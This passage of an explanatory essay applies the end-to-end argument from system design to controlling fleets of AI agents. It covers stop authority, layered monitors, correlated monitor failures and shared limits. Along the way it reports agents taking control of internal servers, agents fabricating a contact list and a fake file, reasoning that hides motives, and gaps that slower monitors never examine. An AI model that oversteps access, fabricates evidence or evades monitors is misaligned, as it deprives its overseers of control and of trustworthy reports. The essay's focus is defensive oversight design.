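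"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. A program on A reads the file from a disk and passes it to the network, which carries it in small packets. A program on B reassembles the packets and writes the file to another disk. A disk fault, a programming mistake or a memory error can damage the file at either end, so a network that checks every packet can catch errors in only part of the transfer.

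To solve this, the program on B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file. A compares this with the original file's checksum, and if they differ, the programs try again. Even a perfect network would not remove the need for this final check.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure at MIT, where programmers relied on the partial checks. The network checked packets as they travelled between gateways, the computers that connected its local networks, but not while a gateway held them in memory. One gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

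Checks along the way can still save a lot of work. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending only the lost packets is much faster than resending the whole file, although the file still needs a final check.

Much of this applies to the purchasing agents. A check inside each agent can't enforce the firm's total limit, but it can stop requests that exceed the agent's own limit before they reach the ledger. The ledger can contain errors, so the firm should compare it with suppliers' invoices and its bank statement. Saltzer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank's audits reveal both withdrawals from the wrong account and faults in the underlying database.

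However, the argument depends on being able to try again. A program can resend a damaged file, but an operator can't take back a leaked password. The argument also assumes that the applications at the ends are working to make the transfer succeed, whereas an AI agent may itself cause the harm. Saltzer and colleagues consider a similar problem when they discuss encryption. They prefer applications to encrypt their own messages, but note that a network can also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from exposing information.

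A third difference is that safety checks often examine only what an earlier check has selected. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with classifiers inspecting a model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The slower stages never examine what the classifiers miss, whereas the final check in the file example covers every file.

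Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. For a live phone call, they recommend accepting slightly damaged sound, because waiting for a perfect copy would cause delays and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. For a recorded message, they favour more checking during transmission because the listener can no longer ask.

### Blocking irreversible actions early

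An early local check is easiest to justify when nobody can undo the action. Suppose 1% of orders to new suppliers are mistakes, each order costs $4,900, and a review costs $20. If the firm can't cancel an order, the expected loss is $49, so a review is worthwhile if it catches more than about 41% of mistakes. If the firm can cancel for $100 and someone notices the mistake in time, the expected loss falls to $1, and reviewing every order in advance would cost more than it saves.

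Reid and colleagues give an example in which a well-timed local check would have been enough. A company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers when it meant to write $10,000. The company corrects the limit partway through several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the company can't reverse the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the overspend, and a cancellation period would have given the company a chance to back out.

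Early blocking works less well when a single action doesn't reveal the harm, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. An operator can instead block the few actions that are recognisable and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending data to an unknown address, and use wider monitoring for the rest.

### Who may stop what

An operator needs to decide in advance who can stop agents and on what evidence. A reviewer who can only approve requests or complain about them has little control. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect.

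For the purchasing firm, the authority might look like this:

| What stops | Evidence | Who or what decides | Harm if the stop is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | The total would exceed the limit | The ledger, automatically | One late purchase |
| One agent | It repeatedly tries to avoid the ledger | A monitor pauses it, and an employee decides whether to restart it | One agent's work waits or passes to another |
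| The whole fleet | Someone has stolen the payment credentials | Security staff, or software if the harm would be too fast for them | All purchasing stops, including urgent orders |

Stopping the whole fleet needs stronger evidence than stopping one agent, because a single mistake affects every agent. Suppose a fleet-wide check runs every ten minutes and wrongly stops all 200 agents 0.1% of the time, or about once a week. If the firm instead checks each agent separately with the same error rate, it will have about 29 mistaken pauses a day. If the pauses are equally long, both arrangements lose the same amount of working time on average. But when one agent stops, the other 199 can take over its urgent orders, which isn't possible when all 200 stop together.

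Restarting agents can also cause trouble. If they normally place one order a minute, a half-hour stop leaves about 30 orders waiting, worth up to $147,000 at $4,900 each. Releasing them together could exhaust the budget or overload a supplier. The firm can reduce this risk by stopping agents in stages and restarting them in groups. For instance, it could require approval for large orders once spending reaches $200,000, much as underfrequency load shedding disconnects customers in several rounds.

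Reid and colleagues include staged limits of this kind among their controls for shared resources, and advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents don't exploit them. An agent that learned of the $200,000 threshold might rush to place large orders before the total reached it. But secrecy also prevents honest users from planning around the limit.

Stopping an agent may not stop the helper agents it has created. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop order pass automatically from each agent to its helpers. The operator can also give every helper a fixed lifespan and cap the number that may run at once.

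OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face break-in make a pause the default when staff are unsure about a severe alert. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, safety, security and research staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had found the agents' message board but let the test continue.

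The two periods can add up to an hour, not counting any time before the system flags the problem. At one order a minute, the purchasing agents could spend $294,000 in that hour, so the rule would take effect too late to protect the firm's budget. The rule would be more useful against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where about half a day passed between the first extraction of internal data and the point when the agents ran their own commands there. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human, which would be faster but would remove a chance to catch a false alarm.

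A broad stop can be very disruptive even when it is deliberate. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold after that. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and prioritised safety and alignment work when moving projects to more secure systems. An operator that stops everything may also stop the work that would help it understand the problem.

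OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An operator could let any responder stop an agent but require a second person, who isn't responsible for the agent's deadline, to approve a restart.

### Checks that don't fail together

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same violations as the first, just as a second relay adds little if it has the same wrong setting. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful orders. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful orders get past both, but if the second misses half of the orders that the first misses, 5% do.

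Language models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with three equally likely wrong answers, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time.

Using models from different companies helps, but may not be enough. In 2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. They needed a check that opened the file and counted the contacts rather than another model's opinion.

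The ledger has this kind of independence because it adds up numbers and doesn't judge whether an agent's explanation is convincing. But it may not be independent in other ways. If its password is stored on a server the agents can control, they may be able to change the total. This is a realistic concern, given that OpenAI's agents took control of Artifactory.

Monitors that read agents' reasoning also depend on that reasoning being accurate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. A check on payments would still work if an agent's reasoning were misleading, so combining one with a reasoning monitor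 is better than using two reasoning monitors.

Operators should also test their checks against attempts to evade them. In an online discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader objected that catching everything employees had reported was a low bar for the monitor. Another replied that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that current monitors would probably notice that reasoning. The reply is reasonable for models that reason openly, but models might stop doing so. The purchasing firm could test its checks more directly by placing fake orders that break its rules and measuring how many the checks and reviewers catch.

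### When one organisation runs every agent

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much the agents are under a common authority. They describe a range of controls and let each organisation choose among them according to its risks and costs. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can apply all the controls described so far.

They particularly favour structured messages between agents. If a purchasing agent must fill in separate fields for the item, quantity, price and delivery date, software can reject an order with a missing price. If the order were free text, the next agent might guess the price. Structured messages also give the operator a convenient place to attach checks.

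The organisation should give each running agent its own identity and link that identity to a responsible person. If all 200 agents shared one account, the ledger could still enforce the $250,000 total, but it couldn't enforce each agent's $5,000 limit or show which agent to pause. The organisation also needs to record the messages and actions that led to each result. Even a complete record may not identify one culprit, because each of the 52 orders that together exceeded the $250,000 total was acceptable on its own.

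An organisation may wrongly believe that it controls the whole system. For example, the purchasing firm might design its agents to deal with human salespeople, and a supplier might later replace its salespeople with AI agents. The firm would then be part of a larger multi-agent system, with no right to inspect or stop the supplier's agents.

### When several organisations share a system

Suppose the 200 agents belong to four firms, with 50 agents each, and the firms share a $250,000 credit line from one supplier. After each firm has placed 13 orders of $4,900, it has spent $63,700, about a quarter of the limit. Together the firms have spent $254,800, which is over the limit, but none of them can detect this from its own records.

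The supplier is in a better position because it receives every order. It could run the ledger and tell each firm whether an order fits within the limit without revealing what the others have bought. If no single party receives all the orders, the firms have to create a shared ledger or divide the credit into quotas. Equal quotas of $62,500 would allow each firm 12 orders of $4,900.

Reid and colleagues think voluntary limits by firms on their own agents are unlikely to solve the problem, because firms that show restraint lose out to those that don't. They therefore favour limits that the shared system enforces through quotas, prices or rationing, with automatic slowdowns or pauses if total use gets too high.

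Firms whose agents interact need both a contract and shared technical systems. The contract can require firms to report incidents, test their agents together and accept a dispute procedure. The technical systems can verify identities, keep a log that no participant can secretly alter, and monitor the combined activity of all the agents. The contract should also settle who may pause another firm's agents, because otherwise a firm that detects a problem in the combined data has no right to stop it.

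Agents from different organisations can read even a structured message differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. It means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so only comparing the two readings reveals the mistake. Software can make this comparison before the order becomes binding if both agents must first restate the terms in full.

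A group-wide monitor may also be the only way to detect price-fixing, because the sellers benefit from it and have little reason to report it. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace look for matching price changes among supposedly independent sellers and automatically suspend trading if necessary. Matching prices alone are weak evidence, as in Anthropic's pricing experiment, so an automatic suspension could punish sellers who are competing normally.

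### When nobody is in charge

On the open internet, agents may deal with others whose owners they can't identify and with whom they share no contract. No organisation receives everyone's records, so none can run a system-level check. Local monitors that exchange messages could in principle replace a central one, but only if their operators agree to take part and report honestly.

Quotas also become unreliable because one person can register many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person. If a marketplace gave every identity a quota of $1,250, someone with 90 identities could spend $112,500. Linking each agent to a verified person would help, but Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted organisation yet issues such identities for agents.

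A firm can still limit its own losses. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat all other agents as untrusted, restrict what its own agents can do, and cap their spending and speed. These local limits protect the firm but don't prevent harm that many firms' agents cause together. For example, thousands of shopping agents might switch to the same seller after a small price cut, then all leave when the seller raises its price. Demand could swing sharply even if each purchase was sensible and within its owner's budget.

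Stopping a failure that spreads between platforms would require their operators to act together. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and computer-security teams coordinate their responses to attacks. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet brought agent platform operators together to set up something similar. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared service and interrupted other companies' business.
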